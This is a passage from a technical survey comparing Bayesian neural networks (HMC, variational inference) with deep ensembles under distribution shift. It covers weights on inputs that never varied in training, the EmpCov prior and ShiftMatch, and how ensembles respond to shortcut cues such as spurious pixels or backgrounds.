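These objections concern how well a network learns the training relation. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic one in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*. The claim that flexible models leave no model uncertainty assumes that the inputs include every relevant feature, measured without error. If a relevant feature is missing, a more flexible model cannot recover the lost information, and the best prediction from the remaining features depends on how common the missing feature's values are, which can differ between training and deployment.

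Flexibility doesn't help with biased labels either. Suppose the instrument that recorded $y$ in the training data read 10% low, so the labels follow $0.9x^2$. Every polynomial of degree two or more can represent that curve exactly, and with enough data they all converge to it. At $x=1$, on the edge of the training range, they predict 0.9 where the truth is 1. With 10,000 points, even the fifth-degree polynomial, whose prediction was so uncertain at $x=2$, has a posterior standard deviation of 0.006 at $x=1$.

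## Inputs that never varied during training

The 10,000 training points made the straight line's posterior too narrow, around a slope and height that were wrong for deployment. Biased data can also leave some weights completely undetermined. If an input had the same value in every training example, the data contain no evidence about its weights, so they stay as uncertain in the posterior as they were before training. A deep ensemble usually sets them close to zero. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) traced a large loss of accuracy in Bayesian neural networks to this difference in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. It is the clearest known case of the two methods reacting differently to the same bias.

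### A pixel that is always black

In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, many pixels near the edge are black in every image. Consider a fully connected network, in which unit $j$ of the first hidden layer computes

$$z_j=\phi\Big(\sum_i x^i w_{ij}+b_j\Big)$$

from the pixel values $x^i$. The function $\phi$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose pixel $k$ is 0 in every training image. Then $x^k w_{kj}$ is 0 whatever the value of $w_{kj}$, and the likelihood doesn't depend on that weight. If the prior makes $w_{kj}$ independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

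$$p(w\mid D)\;\propto\;\underbrace{p(D\mid w_{\text{rest}})\,p(w_{\text{rest}})}_{\text{does not involve }w_{kj}}\;p(w_{kj})$$

The posterior of $w_{kj}$ is therefore the same as its prior, so each posterior sample includes a new random draw of $w_{kj}$ from the prior. The MAP estimate of $w_{kj}$ is instead the value where the prior density is highest, which is zero for the usual Gaussian prior.

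If a pixel is black (0) in every training image, the weights on it keep their prior distribution in the posterior. This makes no difference as long as the pixel stays black. But suppose that a new scanner adds a white border, so that 100 such pixels have the value 1 in deployment. Let the prior variance be 0.01, the value that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used for MNIST. In a posterior sample, the border then changes the input to each hidden unit by the sum of 100 independent draws from the prior. This sum has a variance of $100\times0.01=1$, so its standard deviation is also 1. In the MAP network, the border doesn't change the input. If the digit lights up 100 pixels whose weights have a similar spread, the border affects the hidden units in the posterior sample about as much as the digit does.

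One might hope that averaging over many samples cancels these random shifts, since their mean is zero. It doesn't, because the network is non-linear. A ReLU unit whose input was 0 on the clean image had an output of 0. After a random shift with standard deviation 1, its output averages $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$, and the later layers pass that change on. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that the averaged prediction generally depends on the new pixel value while the MAP prediction does not. They also prove that if the pixel becomes bright enough, the class that a typical sample predicts no longer depends on the rest of the image. (The proof assumes that the other weights are bounded, which isn't strictly true under a Gaussian prior.)

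Bayesian linear regression doesn't have this problem. Its posterior is Gaussian, so the mean and the mode coincide, and because predictions are linear in the weights, the averaged prediction equals the MAP prediction. If a test input differs from the training inputs by a vector $v$ in a direction where they never varied, the prediction changes by $w^\top v$, which has mean zero and variance $v^\top\Sigma_0 v$, where $\Sigma_0$ is the prior covariance. With the 100 pixels, the predicted value stays the same and its variance rises by 1. An uncertainty estimate should behave this way if nothing is known about the new pixels. A network's averaged prediction also becomes less certain, but its best guess gets worse.

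The linear model also shows how constant an input has to be. Along a direction in which the training inputs have mean square $v$, the posterior variance of the weight is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha^2}+\frac{n\,v}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-1}$$

for prior variance $\alpha^2$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ examples. With $\alpha^2=0.01$, 10,000 points and noise of standard deviation 0.1, an input that varied around zero with a standard deviation of only 0.01 halves the prior variance. At 0.1 the variance falls about a hundredfold. More data therefore help if the input varied slightly, and don't help at all if it never varied.

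### Features that depend on one another

Permanently black pixels are easy to find and delete, but the same problem arises less visibly whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training set. Suppose a network for colour images has seen only grey ones, in which the red, green and blue values of each pixel are equal. The training data then determine, at most, the sum of the three weights for that pixel. The data do not constrain the differences between the weights, so these differences are random in each posterior sample. A MAP network gives the three channels equal weight, because equal weights are the smallest with the required sum, and so it treats a coloured image exactly like the grey image with the same average brightness.

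In general, suppose every training input satisfies $\sum_i c_i x^i=c_0$ for some constants, scaled so that $c_0^2+\sum_i c_i^2=1$, and that the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with variance $\alpha^2$. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues show that the combination

$$\sum_i c_i w_{ij}-c_0 b_j$$

keeps its prior distribution, $\mathcal N(0,\alpha^2)$, for every hidden unit $j$, and that the MAP solution sets it to zero. The proof rotates the inputs so that the constant direction becomes a single coordinate whose value is always zero. The rotation leaves an independent Gaussian prior unchanged, and the argument for the black pixel then applies. Including the bias $b_j$ matters in practice because researchers usually rescale pixel values, after which black is some constant other than zero. The network can't distinguish such a pixel from an additional bias, so the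 data can fix only the pixel's total contribution together with the bias.

Convolutional networks slide a small filter over the image, so no weight belongs to a particular pixel, and a black border causes no trouble by itself. But a convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected one applied to each small patch, so trouble can arise when some weighted sum of pixel values is constant across all the patches in the training images. Shifting a digit sideways hardly changes its patches, whereas random noise produces patches unlike any in the training set. Noise should therefore do the most damage to a Bayesian convolutional network and sideways shifts the least, which roughly matches the experimental results.

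Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly by projecting the first-layer weights onto the principal components of the MNIST images, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the lowest-variance components, the HMC samples were spread almost exactly like the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 lowest-variance components hurt the Bayesian network much more than the MAP network, but the two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 highest-variance components. The same reasoning extends to deeper layers, where a hidden unit that outputs zero on all training inputs is equivalent to a pixel that is black in every training image.

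### What protects an ensemble

Each member of a deep ensemble approximates a MAP solution, so lighting pixels that were always black in training barely changes the ensemble's prediction, provided that weight decay has shrunk the weights on those pixels close to zero. The training loss has zero gradient with respect to these weights, so only weight decay can move them. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies them by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda=0.001$, then 5,000 steps shrink them to 0.7% of their starting values. Without weight decay, they keep their random initial values.

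Networks trained without weight decay are often fairly safe too. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that turning it off made little difference to accuracy on most kinds of corrupted MNIST images, although weight decay helped on some, such as Gaussian noise. They attribute this to common initialisation schemes, which start the weights near zero. To test this, they turned weight decay off and drew the starting weights uniformly between $-b$ and $b$, for values of $b$ from 0.001 to 1. Smaller values of $b$ gave better accuracy on most corruptions. In the example with 100 pixels, such weights would shift a hidden unit's input by a random amount with standard deviation $5.8b$, which is 0.006 for the smallest $b$ and 5.8 for the largest. An ensemble with large starting weights and no weight decay would therefore lose its protection and respond to the new pixels much as posterior samples do.

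Most cheap Bayesian approximations benefit from the same protection. SWAG samples around the weights from late in training, by which time they are close to zero in the constant directions, and Monte Carlo dropout uses a network that is itself nearly a MAP solution. Variational inference is a more interesting case. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would reproduce the prior in the constant directions and have the same fault as the exact posterior. The usual version with independent Gaussians, called mean-field, mostly can't. If the data fix the sum of two weights but not their difference, independent Gaussians have to be narrow for both, which makes the difference narrow as well. (The exception is a pixel that is exactly zero, where mean-field inference does match the prior.) The accuracies for a fully connected network on MNIST show the effect:

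| Test images | MAP | Mean-field variational | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed size | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Outlines only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

HMC does much worse than the other methods on noise and brightness, both of which brighten the black edges. On blur and changed size, it performs about as well as variational inference. Variational inference, the cruder approximation, is therefore more robust in just the cases the derivation predicts, but linear dependence can't explain every result in the table. For example, it doesn't explain why variational inference beats MAP on brightness.

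### How much accuracy HMC loses

The effect came to light in the large HMC experiment on CIFAR-10 by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues. They compared HMC with a single network, an ensemble of 50 networks and several cheaper Bayesian methods, all with the same 20-layer architecture. One of these was stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which produces approximate posterior samples by adding noise to ordinary training steps. For the shifted data they used CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur, pixelation and other corruptions at five intensities. Averaged over 16 corruptions and all intensities, the accuracies were:

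| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| Mean-field variational | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |

HMC was the most accurate method on clean images and the least accurate on corrupted ones. The most striking case was the heaviest pixelation, where HMC classified 44% of images correctly and the single network 69%, even though HMC led by more than five points on clean images. A person can still recognise these pixelated images easily. Among the samplers that need less compute, SGLD with momentum and a cyclical learning rate agreed with HMC on more of the corrupted images than plain SGLD did (80.9% against 78.0%) but was less accurate (76.4% against 78.8%).

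At the time, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues instead proposed that individual HMC samples fit the training data less well than ordinary trained networks, and that averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. On MNIST with heavy noise, a single HMC sample classified about 20% of images correctly, compared with nearly 60% for an ordinary network. Their explanation is compatible with the later account, since random weights on the edge pixels would also make each sample sensitive to noise. Unlike theirs, the later account predicts which corruptions reduce accuracy.

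Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues repeated the comparison on networks small enough to run HMC. They used a convolutional network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST. For each, they ran one HMC chain of 100 iterations, discarded the first ten, and compared the result with a MAP solution and a ten-member ensemble. None of the methods used data augmentation, which has no straightforward Bayesian interpretation. On CIFAR-10, HMC performed better than the ensemble on clean images but worse than even a single MAP network on most corruptions. With the convolutional network on MNIST, a Bayesian network with a heavier-tailed Laplace prior did no better than random guessing when fog or brightness was added, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%.

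The networks were also tested on different datasets with the same labels. When the convolutional network trained on MNIST classified photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset, cropped and converted to grayscale), HMC trailed both MAP and the ensemble by nearly 20 points. With fully connected networks, all three methods performed about equally on that task. When the CIFAR-10 network classified photographs from another dataset, STL-10, HMC beat MAP but remained well behind the ensemble. HMC's disadvantage therefore depends on the architecture as well as on the shift.

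Small training sets should have the same problem, because more input directions are constant by chance. With 50 MNIST images, the MAP network reached 66.4% accuracy on the ordinary test set and HMC reached 53.4%. With 100 images, they reached 74.3% and 65.4%, and with 1,000 images, both reached about 90%.

A model that is often wrong can still have good uncertainty estimates if it reports low confidence. The results for uncertainty were more mixed than those for accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10, HMC's log-likelihood and ECE were better than MAP's on average but much worse than the ensemble's when the corruption was heavy. For pixelation and for impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, HMC did worse than MAP on both measures at the highest intensity. On the 20-layer network, HMC's log-likelihood at that intensity was slightly worse than MAP's on average. HMC therefore partly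 compensates for its errors by being less confident, but not enough to match an ensemble. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues add that high uncertainty would itself be a poor result for an image that has changed slightly and is still clearly recognisable.

### When the new input matters

All of these tests favour a model that ignores the new variation, because noise and white borders don't change which digit is in the picture. But training data can't show whether an input that never varied is irrelevant or determines the answer. A MAP network gives such an input zero weight, which protects it if the input is irrelevant but harms it if the input matters.

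Suppose a model predicts whether a drug is safe for a patient, one of its inputs records pregnancy, and nobody in the training set was pregnant. For one woman, the model's log-odds are 2, a probability of 88%. If she becomes pregnant and nothing else changes, every member of an ensemble trained with weight decay still predicts 88%, so their disagreement does not increase. In a Bayesian posterior, the weight on pregnancy keeps its prior distribution. For a logistic regression with a standard normal prior on that weight, and ignoring uncertainty about the other weights, the log-odds now have a standard deviation of 1. Predictions from posterior samples range from 73% to 95% within one standard deviation and average 84%. If pregnancy actually lowers the log-odds by 4, the correct probability is 12%. Both methods are far off, but the posterior does show added uncertainty. This comparison is inferred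 from the derivation above, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues did not test it.

The size of the warning also depends on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the average would fall to 72%. Nothing in the data favours either standard deviation, and people generally choose neural network priors for convenience.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025) start with a similar example in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*. In their logistic regression, one of two inputs is fixed during training, so many decision boundaries fit the training data equally well. Once that input varies, only one of those boundaries may separate the classes. Slavutsky and Blei argue that uncertainty should rise in such a case, and propose a prior that depends on the test input as well as the training inputs. Their example supports the claim that a previously constant input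 can matter, but it doesn't show how a deep ensemble would behave.

Some indirect evidence suggests that HMC is better than an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used the confidence of their CIFAR-10 models to separate familiar images from those of other datasets. The score was the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. On house numbers, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, the scores were nearly equal at 0.857 and 0.853. *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wang and Aitchison, 2022) reports larger gaps in a rerun, with HMC scoring 0.874 against 0.788 on house numbers and 0.851 against 0.830 on CIFAR-100. These images differ from the training set in many ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of inputs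 that never varied, but they show that HMC can be the better detector despite being less robust.

### Changing the prior or the inputs

If the trouble comes from a wide prior in directions where the data are constant, an obvious repair is to make it narrow there. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose the EmpCov prior, named for the empirical covariance of the training inputs, for the first-layer weights:

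$$p(w^1)=\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

where the inputs have mean zero, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If the inputs never vary along some direction, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing there and the prior variance is just $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the 100 white pixels would shift a hidden unit's input by a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. Convolutional networks use the covariance of the patches instead. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

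EmpCov made HMC clearly more robust in most tests and brought it roughly level with deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, including in log-likelihood and ECE. It helped less consistently with the convolutional network on MNIST, where it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3% but barely helped with brightness or fog and slightly hurt with stripes. Fog and brightness raise the average pixel value, and adding a constant $c$ to every pixel shifts a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights. For a filter of 25 weights, each with prior variance 0.01, that sum has a standard deviation of 0.5 under the prior, so a large random shift is likely. A second prior that keeps the sum small largely fixed fog and brightness but didn't help with Gaussian noise. Heavier-tailed priors didn't make HMC as robust as MAP, and sharpening the posterior helped mainly with noise. EmpCov didn't help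 against shortcuts, which vary a great deal in training.

Wang and Aitchison observed that one can get the same effect as EmpCov by keeping an ordinary prior and transforming the inputs, since multiplying the inputs by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ has the same effect as multiplying the weights by it. This led them to a method called ShiftMatch, which changes the likelihood at test time:

1. Collect a batch of test images with the same kind of corruption, and compute the mean and covariance of their features at a given layer.
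2. Subtract that mean and rescale the features so that they are uncorrelated with unit variance.
3. Rescale them again to have the covariance of the training features, and add the training mean.
4. Pass the result to the next layer and repeat.

ShiftMatch leaves the training data unchanged, so the posterior stays the same, and Wang and Aitchison could reuse the compute-intensive HMC samples for CIFAR-10. At the heaviest corruption, ShiftMatch raised HMC's accuracy by 24.6 points, an ensemble's by 12.4 and a single network's by 13.1. HMC and the ensemble then performed about equally. A simpler correction that matches only each channel's mean and variance raised HMC's accuracy by 21.9 points. HMC's larger gain fits the view that inputs outside the training range caused most of its deficit.

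Much of the gain comes from having a whole batch of corrupted images, which the other methods don't need. The gain was smaller in batches that were half clean and half corrupted. Plain deep ensembles also kept the lowest ECE, although Wang and Aitchison caution that ECE is hard to compare between methods whose accuracy differs so much.

Both repairs treat new variation as noise. In the drug example, EmpCov would shrink the weight on pregnancy to nearly zero, and ShiftMatch would remove the variation in that input because it had zero variance in training. The posterior samples would then agree as closely as the ensemble members do. Wang and Aitchison note that Zellner's g-prior, an older prior from regression, does the reverse of EmpCov and allows *larger* weights where the inputs vary little. They suspect that the g-prior suits problems in which informative features have very different scales,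 while EmpCov suits images. Choosing between the two priors requires knowledge of the domain.

### Doubts about the sampler, and larger networks

HMC might also do badly because it hasn't sampled the posterior properly. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) re-examined the three HMC chains that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had released. All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of clean test images, but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. Resampled versions of a single chain agreed on more than 94% of images, whether clean or corrupted, so a shortage of samples doesn't explain the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues conclude that each chain had missed parts of the posterior. If so, the measured accuracies are an imperfect guide to the accuracy of exact Bayesian inference.

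This objection casts more doubt on the numbers than on the explanation. The derivation for the black pixel concerns the exact posterior, so it doesn't depend on HMC. In any region the chains missed, the weights on constant inputs still follow the prior, and better exploration wouldn't change that. It could still change the size of the loss, because an average over more varied networks might be less affected by the random shifts.

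Sharma and colleagues also found the problem on small regression datasets, where HMC is much easier to run. They held out the middle tenth of the data along one input, trained on the rest, and drew posterior samples for only some of the weights, leaving the others at their MAP values. Accuracy on the held-out range first rose and then fell as they sampled more weights. They sampled the weights that were largest in the MAP solution first, so the weights on constant inputs came last. This may partly explain the pattern, although they don't draw this connection. In *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), however, HMC with ReLU units was the most accurate method on a one-dimensional regression with 370 training points and 130 test points from parts of the range missing in training. The only input in that regression varied during training, so the black-pixel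 problem was unlikely to arise, and the two results needn't conflict.

Posterior sampling has since become feasible for larger networks. In *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) collect results for an 11-million-parameter image classifier, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters and a convolutional network with 73 million. On the transformer, sampling matched a deep ensemble's accuracy of 77% and improved the average log-likelihood from −0.99 to −0.77. These comparisons use ordinary test images, and their table reports no accuracy on corrupted ones. Sommer and Rügamer also defend the plain Gaussian prior as a good default, partly because it performs well in such comparisons. Those comparisons wouldn't reveal the black-pixel problem, because inputs that were constant in training stay constant in ordinary test images.

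*Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) reports that samplers of the SGLD family often produce samples that are too similar, and that its more varied samples improved image classification, including on shifted data. This counts against the idea that greater fidelity to the posterior always reduces robustness. However, a sampler can produce more varied networks without spreading out fully in the directions in which the training inputs never varied.

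How far the new samplers spread along the weights on constant inputs may depend on where they start. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) describes a method that starts each chain from a trained member of a deep ensemble. Weight decay has already pushed that member's weights on constant inputs towards zero, so a short chain might stay near zero and keep much of the ensemble's robustness, while a long one would drift out to the full width of the prior. If so, running the sampler for longer would bring it closer to the exact posterior but make it less accurate on corrupted images.

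## Cues that predict the label only in the training data

Unlike an input that never varied in training, a shortcut varies and predicts the label well, so training usually gives it large weights. But the real feature also predicts the label, and the data may not determine how much a prediction should depend on each.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

The pneumonia classifier from earlier can be reduced to a logistic regression with two inputs. Let $c=1$ if the lungs look diseased and $-1$ if they don't, and let $a=1$ if the X-ray has the scanner's mark and $-1$ if it doesn't. The log-odds of pneumonia are $w_c c+w_a a$. If the training X-rays with the mark are exactly those in which the lungs look diseased, then $a=c$ throughout the training set, and the likelihood depends only on $w_c+w_a$.

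Now a patient with diseased lungs has an X-ray without the mark. The log-odds are $w_c-w_a$, a difference that the training data never constrained, so it keeps its prior distribution in the posterior, as with the colour channels of grey images. With independent Gaussian priors of variance $\alpha^2$, the difference has mean zero and variance $2\alpha^2$, so half of the posterior samples base their prediction on the lungs and half on the mark. The MAP solution makes the two weights equal, so every member of an ensemble trained with weight decay predicts exactly 50%. The averaged prediction is 50% for both methods, but only the posterior samples disagree with each other, so part of their uncertainty counts as epistemic. All of the ensemble's uncertainty counts as aleatoric, as if the diagnosis were inherently random.

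The shortcut is often the stronger signal. Suppose the mark is bright, so that $a$ takes the values 3 and −3. Weight decay then favours the mark, since a small weight on it has a large effect. If the log-odds on diseased training images are 5, the MAP weights are $w_c=0.5$ and $w_a=1.5$, and the patient without the mark gets log-odds of $0.5-4.5=-4$. Every ensemble member gives this patient a 98% chance of being healthy. Posterior samples with the same log-odds in training also average −4 on this patient, but with a standard deviation of 1.9 if $\alpha=1$. About 2% of these samples classify the patient by the lungs rather than the mark, and the averaged prediction is still a 94% chance of being healthy. If $\alpha=3$, 24% classify by the lungs and the averaged chance falls to 75%. The posterior therefore also favours the stronger cue, but with some uncertainty, and the amount depends on a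 prior width that can't be checked against the data.

Logistic regression has a single minimum, whereas a neural network has many, so ensemble members can rely on different cues. Whether they do depends on how the cues compare in complexity. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports both outcomes on synthetic data. In one dataset, several cues were equally simple. The ensemble members learned different cues, and combining them improved accuracy. The other dataset had a simple but noisy linear cue and more complex cues that predicted the label better. Every member relied on the linear cue alone and misclassified the same examples, so averaging did not improve accuracy. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved that if a single linear direction separates the classes, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly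 on that direction, no matter how many more complex features are available.

Most real training sets contain some exceptions to the shortcut. Suppose the mark matches the diagnosis in 950 of 1,000 training images and the lungs match it in all of them. A model that uses only the mark can do no better than assign 95% probability to the diagnosis the mark indicates, which lowers its log-likelihood by an average of about 0.2 nats per image. Over 1,000 images, the likelihood favours the lungs by a factor of about $10^{86}$, so an exact posterior would give almost no weight to the model that uses only the mark.

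A flexible network can also follow the mark and memorise the 50 exceptions. This fits the training labels as well as relying on the lungs does, so only the prior or the training procedure can rule it out. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found networks like this, which often reached perfect training accuracy on minority groups, where the shortcut fails, but did consistently badly on new examples from the same groups.

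An ensemble's disagreement can reveal a shortcut only if its members rely on different cues or respond differently when the shortcut cue is missing. If nine in ten training runs follow the shortcut, all five members of an ensemble will follow it 59% of the time and agree on the patient without the mark. A large sample of runs with the same nine-to-one split and confident predictions would have an epistemic term of 0.325 nats. An ensemble can therefore miss a minority explanation just because it is small.

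### Ten pixels that encode the label

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues compared the two kinds of estimate directly on Shift-MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits in which ten pixels encode the label perfectly during training. Those pixels stay unlit in the test images, so a model has to fall back on the digit. The networks, the ten-member ensemble and the HMC procedure were the same as in their corruption tests:

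| Method | Fully connected, accuracy | Fully connected, log-likelihood | Convolutional, accuracy | Convolutional, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.7% | −0.527 | 48.6% | −2.206 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.7% | −0.527 | 73.0% | −1.041 |
| HMC, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | −0.598 | 64.3% | −1.326 |
| HMC, EmpCov prior | 87.0% | −1.146 | 64.4% | −1.450 |

The convolutional MAP network classified nearly half of the digits correctly, but its log-likelihood was barely better than the −2.303 of a uniform guess over ten classes, so it must have assigned high probability to many wrong labels.

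The log-likelihoods also show how much the ensemble members differed. An averaged prediction can't have a lower log-likelihood than its members have on average, and the two are equal only if all members give the correct label the same probability. The fully connected ensemble matched the single MAP network to three decimals, so if that network was typical, the ten members made nearly identical predictions. The convolutional ensemble gained 1.165 nats, so its members must have responded quite differently to the missing pixels.

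With the fully connected network, HMC was more accurate than the ensemble but had a worse log-likelihood. With the convolutional network, it was less accurate. One possible reason for the convolutional result is that HMC ran as a single chain, which may stay among networks that use the cue in similar ways, while ten random starts can land further apart. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues didn't test this, and their table includes neither error bars nor a measure of disagreement. The experiment is good evidence that neither method is reliably safer, but weak evidence about the size of the difference.

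The EmpCov prior, which keeps weights small in directions where the inputs barely vary, didn't help with either architecture. The ten pixels vary strongly and in step with the label, so they contribute heavily to the directions of highest variance. EmpCov permits larger weights in those directions, and samples with larger weights on the pixels change their predictions more when the pixels go dark. This would explain why the fully connected network lost almost four points of accuracy and about half a nat of log-likelihood. A prior that permits larger weights where the training inputs vary more will tend to favour shortcuts.

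### Missing cues and misleading ones

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, studied disagreement between ensemble members. They sorted the MNIST digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and trained ensembles of three small convolutional networks on 10,000 images. In one version of the data they coloured the digits red, green or blue by class, and in another they added a single coloured pixel in the top left corner. The cue appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They then tested each ensemble on images without the cue, all showing the digit 0, which none of the networks had seen.

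When 95% or 100% of the training images had colour, the epistemic term for the zeros was close to its maximum and the aleatoric term was near zero, which happens when each of the three members is almost certain of a different class. Networks trained without a shortcut showed a wide mix of confidence and disagreement on the same zeros. The plots cover only the fifth of predictions with the lowest confidence, so they overstate the uncertainty for a typical image. However, Wimmer and colleagues report that the pattern held for virtually all of the zeros when every training image had colour. Ensembles of five also disagreed strongly under the colour cue.

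The single pixel had a weaker effect. It caused clear disagreement only when it was in nearly all of the training images. When it was in every image, the ensemble members came to agree again later in training, even though they hadn't learned the digits properly. This ensemble finished at 68% accuracy on ordinary, uncoloured digits from the familiar classes, compared with 97% for one trained without any shortcut. The ensemble trained with colour in every image reached only 41%, when guessing would give 33%.

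All three members may have relied on colour, and the training data may not have determined how they would respond to an uncoloured digit. This would explain the colour result more simply than each member having a different shortcut.

A white digit has high values in the red, green and blue channels at once. Every training image was coloured and none had this pattern, so each member's answer is more or less arbitrary. This is an inference, since Wimmer and colleagues didn't examine which features the members used. They also didn't test any images with a misleading colour. If all three members had learned to associate red with the digits 1 to 3, they would probably all give the same confident wrong answer for a red 7.

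Wimmer and colleagues note that shortcuts can occur without conflict if all the models learn the same one. They also point out that the ensembles trained on coloured digits flagged the zeros as unfamiliar far more clearly than the ensemble trained on plain digits, although they were much worse at recognising digits. Strong disagreement on unfamiliar images is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the right features.

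### Whether different shortcuts cancel

A common argument for ensembles is that their members' shortcuts partly cancel. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, a collection of datasets with real distribution shift, argue that each member is a functionally different explanation of the data and so has different spurious correlations, whose effects partly disappear in the average. Their weather results fit this. Ten models of air temperature, trained on some climates and seasons, had an error of 1.52 degrees on familiar conditions when averaged, compared with 1.60 for a single model. On snowy and polar climates later in the year, the figures were 2.37 and 2.60. Averaging thus helped more under shift, but it removed only a small part of the extra error. The results also don't show that shortcuts were involved, because averaging reduces any kind of variation between models. (These models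 were ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks.)

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, give a more precise account. Suppose that in training, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass:

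| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Two models can both be wrong while their average is right, if they agree on the real feature and their errors favor different classes. Lin and colleagues found many such cases on shifted versions of ImageNet. But they averaged the weights of a pre-trained model and a fine-tuned version of it, and those two probably differ more than two models trained from different random starts. They also warn that if one model is much more confident than the other, the confident model's shortcut dominates the average.

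If both models use the background, the average is still (0.4, 0.6, 0) and the answer is still "cow". The correction also needs at least three classes. With two classes, if every model gives the wrong class more than half of the probability, the average does too, so the ensemble is wrong whenever all its members are.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested a two-class case on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They removed every training image in which bird and background didn't match. A two-member ensemble then got 34.8% right on its worst group, which is worse than guessing. Using a few labelled images to choose the better member raised this only to 36.0%, so neither member can have relied much on the bird. In a simpler problem with three input features, independently trained models all used a roughly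 equal mix of the three, much as the MAP weights were split between the lungs and the mark.

A thesis by Hidayat (2026), *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, helps to reconcile these results by varying how hard the shortcut is to learn. Hidayat placed MNIST digits on photographs, with a separate set of $N$ backgrounds for each digit, so that a network could score perfectly by memorising which backgrounds go with which digit. More backgrounds make this harder. At test time the same backgrounds appeared with the wrong digits. The results for a small convolutional network were:

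| Backgrounds per digit | Single network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 32 or more | above 91% | little further gain |

With eight backgrounds, the share of predictions that matched the background's digit fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. Ensembling helped most where the shortcut was hard enough that training runs relied on it to different degrees. The ensemble members made the same errors when the shortcut was easy and had few errors to correct when it was difficult.

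These networks used squared error as their loss. With cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, a single network reached about 38% at eight backgrounds and the ensemble about 37%, so ensembling gave no gain. The largest gain with cross-entropy at any number of backgrounds was 5.3 points. Hidayat also found that one larger network could beat two smaller ones with about the same total number of parameters, by 25 points in one setting. This is a synthetic test in a bachelor's thesis, but it matches the other evidence that shortcuts cancel across an ensemble when chance decides which one each network learns, but not when one cue is much easier to learn than everything else.

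### What averaging does for the worst-served group

Under subpopulation shift, shortcuts often hurt rare groups most, because a cue that works for the majority can fail for these groups without lowering overall accuracy much. Researchers disagree about whether ensembling helps rare groups.

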